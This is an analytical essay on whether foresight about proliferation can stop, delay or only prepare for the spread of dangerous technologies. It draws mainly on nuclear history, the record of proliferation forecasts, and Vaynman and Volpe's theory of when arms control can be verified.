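# Can foresight of proliferation risks stop a technology or only prepare for it?

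## What stopping, delaying and preparing mean

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or other dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it. While one or a few states hold a technology, officials and scientists can usually form some view of who will want it next and how hard it will be to get. Before it spreads, they have to decide whether to try to keep it from everyone else, try to slow its spread while expecting it to spread eventually, or assume that many will have it and work to reduce the harm. Governments, companies and researchers have faced this choice over nuclear weapons, missiles and drones, encryption, hacking tools, blinding lasers, autonomous weapons, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules and, most recently, advanced AI models.

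An early and unusually explicit record of the choice is a statement that President Truman read to reporters on 15 November 1945, just over three months after Hiroshima (Truman Library 1945). Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, who also signed it, wrote that there could be "no adequate military defense" against the new weapons and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. They offered to keep sharing basic science with any country that did the same, but said they would withhold detailed industrial know-how until there were enforceable checks, acceptable to all nations, against its use for weapons. They proposed a United Nations commission to work on those checks. They also conceded that no system of checks would by itself stop a nation bent on aggression, but since they had ruled out military defence, they had little to rely on except withholding know-how.

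### The terms

Nonproliferation is the whole effort to prevent the spread of a weapon, by limiting either access to the technology or the desire for it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2019) defines the word in nearly the same way, as preventing acquisition by "dissuading or impeding access" to sensitive technologies, material and expertise. Harris's *Concluding Observations*, which compares how governments control nuclear, biological and information technology, describes how the US Nunn-Lugar programme did some of both after the Cold War. The programme helped Russia and other former Soviet republics lock up dangerous materials and moved former weapons scientists into peaceful work.

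Denial is narrower and means keeping a technology from others by withholding materials, equipment, knowledge or access. For example, the members of the Australia Group, a club of exporting countries, control exports of more than 125 pathogens and toxins, and of nine categories of equipment, that could help someone make a biological weapon. Denial is easiest where there is a bottleneck, an input that a weapon requires and few can supply, such as enriched uranium.

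Delay is denial that its own authors expect to fail eventually and value for the time it buys. The policy of November 1945 was delay in this sense, since leaders who thought a monopoly impossible could only hope to gain time for the commission. (Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, has a name for time of this kind in AI: the "adaptation buffer" between a capability's foreseeable arrival at the frontier and its wide availability.)

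Preparation, which some authors call adaptation or resilience, means reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread. For example, troops can train to keep operating after a chemical attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's objective to "deny the effects" of such weapons through layered defences is also preparation, though "deny" can suggest otherwise. Their other objectives include reducing the incentives to pursue the weapons and raising the barriers to getting them, and they want commanders to support all of these where appropriate. A government can therefore pursue more than one course, but it has to decide where most of the money and attention goes. The courses sometimes conflict, because keeping knowledge secret from rivals may also keep it from people building defences.

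### Supply, demand and agreed restraint

Nonproliferation can work on supply or on demand. Supply-side measures limit the materials, equipment and knowledge that a would-be builder can get, through export controls, secrecy laws or guards on a stock of plutonium. Demand-side measures change whether anyone wants the weapon. An ally's promise of protection can do this, and so can a deal between rivals, as when Argentina and Brazil both gave up their nuclear weapons programmes. Peter Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American nuclear specialists have disagreed since 1945 about which side matters more.

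Supply alone poorly explains how many states try to build nuclear weapons, which is the case for looking at demand. Kincade (1995), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, observed that bomb designs and fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction) had become easier to obtain, yet the number of states trying to build a bomb had levelled off and begun to fall. He concluded that decisions inside those states, about cost and domestic politics among other things, mattered at least as much as what suppliers refused to sell. The decline did not rule out further proliferation, since North Korea, one of the four countries he listed as still trying, has since succeeded. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, reports that specialists traditionally concentrated on controlling supply, but that as the barriers have come down, more of them acknowledge a need to reduce demand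 and to respond where prevention has failed.

Supply and demand also affect each other, and the political scientist Scott Sagan complains that sorting causes into these two categories has drawn attention away from this. For example, a state that acquires nuclear technology also acquires engineers and officials whose careers depend on it. On the standard account, which Kincade summarises, this bureaucracy adds to the original drive for a bomb. If so, a supply-side measure that keeps the programme from starting also limits later demand.

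States can also agree to restrain themselves, and the agreements differ in what they leave alone. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort them by the point in a weapon's life at which they apply:

- A nonproliferation regime, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, aims to prevent access to the underlying technology.
- A ban leaves the technology available and prohibits making or stockpiling the weapon. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions are of this kind; nobody tried to stop states from understanding explosives.
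- A limit on numbers lets states build the weapon and caps how many they may hold in peacetime, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for large warships.
- A limit on use governs what armed forces may do with a weapon that they already have. Early in the twentieth century states tried this with submarines, and the restraint did not last once they discovered how hard it was to follow the rules in war.

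Only a nonproliferation regime depends on keeping the technology scarce, so a state that expects the technology to spread can still seek a ban or a limit on use, provided others also want one.

### Access and effective use

Civilian demand complicates every attempt to restrict access. The three leaders of 1945 noted that military use of atomic energy depends largely on the same methods and processes as industrial use. Harris places dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and military uses, on a spectrum. Nuclear technology is at one end because it began as a weapons project and has few civilian applications. By her count, 15 countries had plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and fewer than ten supplied the technology. Information technology is at the other end, with no special materials, billions of computers and unlimited legitimate uses. Biology lies in between.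 The closer a technology is to the information technology end, the more legitimate users denial hurts and the less likely it is to work. Scharre and Lamberth consider a ban on all military applications of AI probably infeasible because AI is a general-purpose technology, but they think agreements on specific uses may be possible.

Those who acquire a technology may still be unable to use it well. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear equipment abroad, apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Michael Aaron Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that it is entirely unclear who in Libya could have run it. Harris similarly argues that although more and more people could create a dangerous pathogen, producing a weapons-grade agent and spreading it effectively remain much harder than most people believe.

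Much of this gap consists of tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and cannot fully pass on in documents. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, and MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, remark that nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions. They and Dennis find that the history of the bomb also shows the limits of written knowledge. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain started from the same design, with scientists who had worked on it, and also took longer than the original project. In the United States, designers at a second weapons laboratory, founded at Livermore in 1952, had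 access to everything that the first laboratory at Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing.

None of these cases isolates the effect of missing tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to create a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions, and the Livermore team had chosen unfamiliar designs and materials. But the cases are consistent with one another, and Dennis concludes from them that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop.

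There are two further reasons for caution. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Tacit knowledge can also become less of a barrier over time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. A forecast based on the skill a technology requires now will go wrong once someone sells a product that supplies that skill.

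### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why technologies are hard to steer. They are easy to change early on, when nobody can tell what their effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is often "part of the whole economics and social fabric", as Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him. His example was the car. In 1908 designers could have altered it with little trouble, but no one could have predicted its air pollution. Once the pollution was obvious, industries and habits had grown up around the existing design.

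Foresight about a dangerous technology is most valuable early, when denial is easiest because there are few suppliers to persuade and few civilian users to compensate. But that is also when there is least evidence about who will get the technology or what they will manage to do with it. Two early misjudgments made other countries seem closer to having the atomic bomb than they were. According to Dennis, the United States built the bomb believing it was racing Nazi Germany, but the Germans decided against a comparable project at about the time Roosevelt gave his first approval, in October 1941. Physicists also underestimated the work. Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

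*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on environmental and safety regulation, argues from the record of recent decades that Collingridge's argument does not prove control is hopeless. When a new technology does harm in a familiar way, regulators need not wait for the harm to occur to learn about it. Weapons technologies also vary in how early their dangers can be recognised. Harris notes that the destructive power of nuclear technology was clear from the outset, whereas people recognised the dangers of biological and information technology only after legitimate uses had become well established. Leaders in 1945 knew what the bomb did but not who would build one or when, which is a smaller uncertainty than not knowing what harm a technology can do.

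### Degrees of stopping

To "stop" a technology could mean that no one has it, that few have it, or that others get it later than they would have. People who argue about whether nonproliferation works often have different meanings in mind. Complete absence is rare. Kincade describes the aim of nuclear nonproliferation as holding the number of nuclear states to the smallest manageable number above zero. A world with nine of them may count as a success by that standard, though not by the standard of abolition. Scharre and Lamberth also treat success as a spectrum, and think an agreement that works only in part can still reduce harm. Even the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons have had violators, and some agreements hold for a period and then collapse when the technology or the politics changes.

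What counts as having a weapon is also not clear-cut. Kincade thinks the important distinction is between a weapons programme and a force that a state could actually deploy, and he argues that a deployable force had become harder to achieve even as a prototype became easier. South Africa built about six bombs and then dismantled them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that even the knowledge of how to make such weapons could be lost. If design work stopped and the last experienced designers had no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and a state that wanted them again would have to repeat some of the original work.

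Delay is the hardest of these results to measure, because it requires guessing when the technology would have spread without the policy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than four years after Truman and the two other leaders signed their declaration, and there was still no international system of control. It is difficult to say how much of that interval was due to the withholding, because Fuchs had handed over the design before the declaration and much of the remaining work was industrial.

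## Forecasting how far a weapon will spread

In June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, seven scientists who had worked on the bomb at the University of Chicago predicted in a report to the US government that the United States could keep the weapon to itself for a few years at most (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). They argued that secrecy would not preserve the monopoly, because the basic physics was common knowledge and Soviet scientists had enough experience to retrace the American work. Cornering the uranium supply would not work either, because Western powers controlled the largest known deposits but not the old Czech mines, and the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, very probably had large reserves of its own.

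The scientists also predicted that, without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They thought other nations might then take three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to match the United States if it kept working intensively. The first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, came four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

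Franck and colleagues used these figures to argue for restraint and, as a fallback, preparation. They wanted an agreement with real controls. In case there was none, they wanted experts to start work at once on how to move industry and people out of the big cities, since the years before other countries caught up might be the only time to do it.

### Estimates of the Soviet bomb

US intelligence agencies had up to four more years of evidence but did worse. In 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. They later gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive). *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a survey of sixty years of nuclear forecasts, records that the CIA circulated the mid-1953 date again five days before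 the Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, analysts repeated that date three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb.

The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee (1949), which included the CIA, the armed services and other agencies, explained these dates in a covering note to its July 1949 estimate. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, usually heavy water or very pure graphite. The committee had proof of a large Soviet programme to produce heavy water, and it calculated that reactors using only heavy water could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. It allowed for mid-1950 because there were signs that the Soviet Union had finished a plant for extracting plutonium. It had not heard even a poor-quality rumour of suitable Soviet graphite,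 but said it could not rule out a graphite reactor. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb did come from a graphite reactor, so the analysts had based their dates largely on the wrong type of reactor.

American analysts also neglected some of the intelligence they had. Burr (2009), in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, describes a CIA estimates office so absorbed in broad Soviet intentions that it treated nuclear work as marginal. American agents had obtained details of distilled calcium production in Soviet-occupied Germany, but the office did not take them into account, even though distilled calcium was needed to make uranium metal. The analysts also did not yet know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project.

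After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that he did not think the agency had been surprised, because its forecast was off by only a few months. That is roughly true measured from mid-1950, but the agency had given that as the earliest possible date, and the test came about ten months before it. Measured from mid-1953, the date the agency had called most probable, the error was nearly four years. Because the agency had not said how likely each date was, Hillenkoetter could pick the closer one after the test.

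The Chicago scientists perhaps did better because they started from how long the work had taken Americans and asked whether Soviet scientists were good enough to repeat it. They were also right about uranium. According to the July 1949 estimate, the Soviet Union was getting most of its ore from abroad, chiefly from Saxony and the Czech mines. But they had some luck, since they did not know about Fuchs's spying, and one good forecast is only weak evidence that their method works.

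### Kennedy's warning

By 1963 four countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, Kennedy (1963) explained why he kept working for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Unless the effort succeeded, he said, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also thought a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had the weapons.

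People often repeat these figures without the condition. Yusuf, for example, says Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states by the 1970s, which leaves out the condition about the test ban and turns a total into an increase.

Even the figures Kennedy actually gave were far too high. China tested in 1964 and India in 1974, so six countries had exploded a nuclear device by 1975. Most specialists believe Israel had also built bombs by then, although it has never said so, and including it makes seven. India called its explosion peaceful, so a strict count of declared nuclear-weapon states would be five. All these counts are less than half the lower figure Kennedy gave for 1975.

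Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, counted nine nuclear-armed states, and the usual count today is the same nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The total may have reached ten in 1991, or eleven with India, but only if one includes South Africa, which was then dismantling its bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up. Those three may not have been able to fire them. By Pelopidas's count, the number was back to six or seven within five years.

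Five weeks earlier, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a memorandum on how nuclear weapons might spread with and without a test ban. As Yusuf summarises it, McNamara thought at least eight more countries might acquire the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many others might follow later, because the cost of making nuclear weapons could fall by a factor of two to five.

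Four of the eight countries eventually built bombs. China and Israel did so within the decade McNamara's forecast covered, India a little over a year after it ended, and South Africa later still.

McNamara also rated how much each country wanted the weapon, but Kennedy did not mention these ratings in public. McNamara rated China's motivation high, Israel's moderate to high, West Germany's moderate, and the other five countries' low or unclear. Egypt, which was not among the eight, got the same rating as Israel. A forecast based on ratings of moderate to high or above would have named China, Israel and Egypt, and would have been right about two of the three over the following decade. The ratings gave little warning of India or South Africa, so they were more useful over ten years than over twenty.

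### Countries and dates

Yusuf found that every country that went on to build nuclear weapons had already appeared on somebody's list of suspects. Forecasters did much worse on dates. He sets these US intelligence projections against the first tests:

| Country | Year of projection | Projected first test | Actual first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1946 | 1953 | 1949 |
| Soviet Union | 1948 | 1950–53 | 1949 |
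| China | 1957 | after 1967 | 1964 |
| China | 1960 | 1962–64 | 1964 |
| China | 1963 | 1963–64 | 1964 |
| India | 1963 | 1967–68 | 1974 |
| India | 1966 | 1967 | 1974 |

The Soviet bomb came earlier than forecast and the Indian bomb later. Yusuf's own table shows that the intelligence estimates of 1960 and 1963 both included the right year for China's first bomb, so his claim that the agencies completely missed China's progress is too harsh. Between those estimates, the agencies had decided that the loss of Soviet help might delay China by several years. They also expected China to use plutonium and thought it would not have enough enriched uranium until 1966 at the earliest, but its first bomb used enriched uranium. A forecaster can be right about when a country will get the bomb and wrong about how it will make it, which is a serious mistake if the aim is to stop that country.

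The lists were long, so it is less impressive than it sounds that they included every eventual nuclear state. Yusuf calculates that if every country once considered a leading suspect had built nuclear weapons, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers when he wrote. In 1966, the British writer Leonard Beaton named 24 countries that could acquire nuclear weapons by 1995. Two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, built bombs.

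Yusuf thinks forecasts were so pessimistic mainly because forecasters treated the ability to build a bomb as a decision to build one. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted the temptation once it was physically able. Only four countries had built a bomb by then, and Healey was probably wrong even about the record so far. A 1962 survey by Beaton and John Maddox dated Canada's ability to build a bomb to 1957, and Canada had not built one.

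The most systematic study of the time, by the National Planning Association, a US research group, used measures of industry and technology. It found in 1960 that 12 countries could each make two to four plutonium weapons within five years. Most of those countries never tried, but this does not show that the study was wrong, because a list of countries that could build nuclear weapons is not a forecast of how many will.

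In a table of ten countries, Beaton and Maddox (1962) gave the date by which each could build a bomb and, separately, the mood of its government and public. They marked China and West Germany as inclined towards nuclear weapons, and India and Israel as creating an option. They described the other six as mostly hostile to a national force or wanting only an arrangement with allies. Of the first four, all but West Germany later built bombs, and none of the other six did. Their written forecast was less accurate than the table, because they expected India and Israel to keep abstaining.

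China then tested a nuclear weapon, and four years after that survey Beaton produced his list of 24. Yusuf sees forecasts becoming gloomier again after India's test in 1974 and after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's sales network in 2003. But a test by one country is limited evidence about what twenty others want.

These forecasts affected what officials thought they could achieve. In 1975 the CIA named ten countries with the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives. The most realistic policy it could suggest was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Two of the ten, again Pakistan and South Africa, later built bombs. Officials who believed the forecast would have settled for delaying the other eight, which never built one.

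Yusuf relied on declassified US documents and writing in English, so Soviet and Chinese forecasts are missing, and few US estimates from after the Cold War were public. He also complains that almost no forecasters except the National Planning Association explained how they reached their numbers. This makes it hard to tell whether the accurate forecasters had a better method or were lucky.

### Warnings that change the outcome

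Kennedy's figures can be read more charitably, as a self-defeating forecast. If a president's warning of 15 or 20 nuclear powers alarms governments enough to prevent that outcome, the warning will look false afterwards because it worked. Henry Sokolski, a specialist in nonproliferation policy, reads Kennedy this way, as warning of what could happen rather than predicting what would. Kennedy's wording supports this reading, since the figures depended on the failure of the test-ban talks.

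Those talks partly succeeded. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Because the talks didn't fail completely, nobody can strictly score Kennedy's forecast of what would happen if they did. Still, it is hard to give the treaty much credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, since China refused to sign it and India signed but later tested underground. If Kennedy's warning prevented a dozen nuclear powers, it must have worked mostly through other measures.

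Pelopidas distrusts this way of arguing. He thinks American experts and officials have read nuclear history since the 1960s on the assumption that the number of nuclear-armed states must keep rising. He traces much of this assumption to the word "proliferation", which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied to nuclear weapons in 1961. In biology the word describes cells multiplying by division, and Pelopidas argues that it makes the spread of weapons seem automatic and leaves out the political decision to build them. People who think this way remember the times a state unexpectedly built a bomb and forget the more frequent times a state unexpectedly did without one. When the spread is slower than they feared, they credit past policy and recommend more of it.

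Even on his broadest count, only 39 of 192 states had ever engaged in nuclear activity that might have led to a weapon. Of those, ten had acquired nuclear weapons and 28 had given up. Egypt's case fits poorly with the idea of a chain reaction. It began a weapons programme in the 1950s, when little was known about Israel's programme, and abandoned it around the start of the 1970s, when much more was known and Egypt's own military position had worsened.

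Even if spread was never inevitable, the warnings may still have been useful. Some of the 28 states may have stopped because of measures that officials adopted in response to the warnings. Pelopidas's figures show how often states stopped, but finding out why requires other evidence.

### Telling an averted danger from a false alarm

An averted danger and a false alarm both leave a country without a bomb, so we have to look at the country's history to tell them apart. The most useful evidence is whether it had taken steps towards a bomb. If its government hired weapons designers or seriously debated a programme and then stopped, the danger may have been averted. If it never took a step, the warning was more likely a false alarm, although an early promise of protection could have kept the country from starting.

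Whether a country ever had a weapons programme can be hard to establish even decades later. Yusuf writes that the European countries on the lists that stayed non-nuclear never started one. Pelopidas counts Sweden and Switzerland among the states that engaged in military nuclear activities but stopped short of a bomb. He seems likely to be right at least about Sweden, in which case McNamara had better reason to list Sweden in 1963 than the outcome suggests.

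If a country had lost interest in the weapon before anyone acted on the warning, the action cannot have been the reason it abstained. It also helps to compare countries that received a promise of protection, or joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with similar ones that did not. The forecaster's notes from the time are evidence as well. McNamara rated the motivation of Australia and Japan as low or unclear, so an official could not fairly cite their abstention as a great success for the policies that followed.

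It should also be possible to prove a warning wrong. When inspectors found no nuclear weapons in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, according to Pelopidas, experts first suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria or destroyed them just before the war. Either explanation was possible, but if the absence of weapons can always mean that someone hid them or that good policy prevented them, no outcome counts against the forecast. False alarms also do harm, because fear of an imminent bomb can make a preventive war seem prudent.

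### What a usable forecast states

Kennedy gave a number, two dates and a condition. He did not say which countries he meant, so his listeners could not tell whom to reassure or pressure. McNamara's list was more useful in this respect because it named countries, and West Germany and India would need quite different treatment.

Forecasters also have to specify which capability they mean. "Nuclear power" can cover anything from a single test device to an arsenal of missiles, and defences that make sense against one may be useless against the other. Franck and colleagues distinguished between overcoming the American head start and drawing even with the United States, which they expected to take more than twice as long. In its 1975 study, the CIA similarly separated nuclear explosives from sophisticated means of delivering them, which it expected to stay out of new nuclear states' reach for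 well over a decade. Yusuf found that forecasts about delivery held up fairly well, except in the case of China.

A forecast should give the date as a range with a probability attached, so that nobody can later choose the convenient end of it, as Hillenkoetter did. It should also specify the starting point. A country estimated to need five years from the decision to build a bomb may never have one, because it may never make that decision.

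Finally, the forecaster must state what policy the forecast assumes, and preferably give one figure for if governments act and another for if they do not. For India in 1963, such a forecast might have been that the country could explode a plutonium device within about five years, had not decided to do so, and would be more likely to decide to if China tested first. Only one of the two cases will happen, so part of the forecast will remain untested. But officials can check the rest over time and revise it after events such as a Chinese test or the failure of treaty talks.

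## Judging whether a technology can be monitored

Officials who expect a weapon to spread may want an agreement to limit it, but first they need to know whether they could catch violators. Catching them is hard when the technology also has civilian uses, because a violator can claim to be doing something harmless. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have limited missiles and warships but not anti-satellite weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain the difference with two properties of a technology, which they call distinguishability and integration.

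Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four things: what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions are developed the same way, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could turn a civilian version into a weapon. A battleship is easy to distinguish from a cargo ship because it has big guns and heavy armour and is built through a specialised process. The harder a technology is to distinguish, the more closely states need to monitor it, through better spying or closer inspection.

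The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production in Germany after the First World War, but many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. The Allies told their inspectors to separate general-purpose machines from those meant especially for war material, but the inspectors found that many machines could do both jobs. Vaynman and Volpe recount that one firm, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under the guise of railway work. Inspectors had to keep making surprise visits, which Germany accepted only because it had lost the war.

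Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It depends on the range of uses and on how cheap each additional unit is, and it determines how much an inspection reveals beyond whether a country is complying. If two countries banned armed drones and let each other's inspectors into civilian drone factories to verify the ban, the inspectors would also learn how many military drones those factories could build in a war and where a saboteur might do the most damage. They might also learn trade secrets. Uranium enrichment is less integrated, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns very little about the host country's tanks or aircraft.

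Together the two properties produce four cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | The technology itself puts little in the way of an agreement. Examples: long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Inspections would give away a lot, but states can watch from outside or restrict what inspectors see. Examples: warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need close inspections and can usually tolerate them. Examples: nuclear technology, long-range rockets before 1970 | States need close inspections and cannot tolerate them. Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 |

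Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand case the "dead zone". They claim that technology narrows or widens the range of agreements states could accept, not that it alone decides whether states agree.

### The 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in modern times, and found 24. They started from existing lists by historians, economists and the US government, and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. For each technology they wrote a case study, rated distinguishability as high or low, and rated military and civilian integration separately. They then looked at whether states had sought limits and what obstacles they had met. Five technologies changed so much over time that Vaynman and Volpe split each into two periods, which makes 29 episodes.

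*Dual Use Deception* rates 23 of these episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as counting against it. This record is suspiciously good, since the same two people rated the technologies and judged how well the episodes fit the theory.

Counting the agreements in Vaynman and Volpe's table is a cruder test but requires less judgement. States reached some kind of agreement in all 18 episodes in which the technology was easy to distinguish, although in three of these the victors of a war imposed it on the losers. States reached an agreement in only four of the 11 episodes in which the technology was hard to distinguish. Of those 11, they reached agreements on three of the six technologies that Vaynman and Volpe class as having few uses, and on one of the five with many. This is fairly good evidence that distinguishability matters,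 but the evidence for integration is thin and depends on a doubtful classification.

The doubt concerns chemical and biological weapons. The table rates chemical technology and modern biotechnology identically, as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. But Vaynman and Volpe group chemical technology with nuclear technology and put biotechnology in the dead zone. These placements happen to fit the treaties, since the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has intrusive inspections and the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification measures. If both technologies belonged in the dead zone, the chemical treaty would be a clear exception to the theory.

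The theory is better at explaining what form an agreement takes. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections because intelligence services could tell from the guns, armour and engines whether a shipyard was building a warship. Combat aircraft and armoured vehicles are just as recognisable but smaller and easier to hide, so the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe included inspections, with limits on when and where they could take place.

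Nuclear technology needed much closer inspection, through the safeguards system, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. They raised no concern that inspectors would learn about the rest of their defences, as one would expect if inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about anything else.

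States also agreed to limits on early drones, when armed forces had many uses for them and civilians had few. They considered further limits after 2006, when civilian drones had become common and looked much like military ones, but reached no agreement. The same was true of cyber weapons.

### The missile freeze and the 1970s

Vaynman and Volpe use long-range rockets as their main example of a technology that became easier to control. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed to a disarmament conference in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences. At that time the same types of rocket often launched satellites and carried warheads. A modified intercontinental missile had put Sputnik into orbit in 1957, and modified Atlas missiles carried the first American astronauts to orbit the Earth. US intelligence had located the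 main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but it reported that the space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites.

The freeze would have left space rockets unlimited, so the Americans needed to stop the Soviet Union from stockpiling "space" rockets and later converting them into missiles. Under the plan Vaynman and Volpe describe, each side would have declared the factories that made missiles and space boosters, given notice of its production plans and of every launch, explained what each booster was for, and let inspectors look at each vehicle before launch. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and the talks failed.

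Over the following years, space rockets and missiles became less alike. Space rockets became larger, mostly kept using liquid fuel and still needed days of preparation on open launch pads at well-known sites. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so both countries moved them into hardened underground silos and later onto mobile launchers, and increasingly gave them solid fuel. By 1971 US intelligence could easily tell one from the other. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two SALT agreements of the 1970s limited long-range missiles, with each side checking compliance through its own satellites and other intelligence. Later treaties brought inspections back, but only for military missiles, and did not require visits to space factories or launches.

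By the 1970s the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles. In 1964 it was behind and expected to catch up soon, so a freeze would have kept it behind. Satellites had improved too. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the 1971 estimate attributed the new confidence to differences between the rockets, not to better cameras, but the cameras still had to be good enough to tell silos from launch pads.

There are also signs that the Americans would not have gone through with their own plan. In 1964 officials noted that inspecting re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, could reveal secrets about warheads and devices for getting past defences. They decided that such inspections were not in the US interest. The freeze might well have failed even if the rockets had looked different.

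A comparison with anti-satellite weapons is more convincing, because it involves the same two governments in the same years. Early satellites were easy to tell apart by their orbits and radio signals, and in 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections. During the 1970s spacecraft became more manoeuvrable, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The two governments tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned systems. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

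Those talks had stalled by the time the two governments signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979, so bad relations cannot be the whole explanation. In the late 1980s, they devised elaborate inspections for missiles but again failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration had told Congress in a 1984 report that a full ban was impossible to verify because many ordinary spacecraft could serve as weapons, and that inspections might disclose too much about other American space systems. These are the two reasons that Vaynman and Volpe would expect. They would have suited an administration that did not want a ban, but they were not obviously wrong.

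Rockets have stayed fairly easy to distinguish, but being able to check an agreement has not been enough to make governments want to keep the limits in place. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) records that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026.

### Bottlenecks, suppliers, skill and cost

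Vaynman and Volpe study whether states can verify an agreement. Denial does not always require an agreement, because a supplier can refuse to sell without inspecting anything. Their data include export-control clubs, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, which they note work differently from other agreements. A breach occurs when a member makes a sale, not when the buyer builds a missile, so what matters is whether each member can keep track of its own exporters.

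A supply bottleneck can matter more than distinguishability for limiting a technology's spread. Vaynman and Volpe left components and means of production out of their 24 technologies but gave some of them a quick rating. They rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone. Yet if only two or three countries could make a kind of chip, they could withhold it from everyone else without knowing what any buyer meant to do with it. They would have to agree to do so, which gets harder with each new supplier. Enrichment technology still has so few suppliers that most of them can be brought together to negotiate.

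The need for tacit knowledge also helps monitors. A state that has obtained designs and equipment still has to learn how to use them, as the Soviet and British bomb programmes did, and the failed tests and years of work give others more chances to notice. If a company sells a machine that supplies the skill, others have less time to notice, even though the technology is no harder for an inspector to distinguish.

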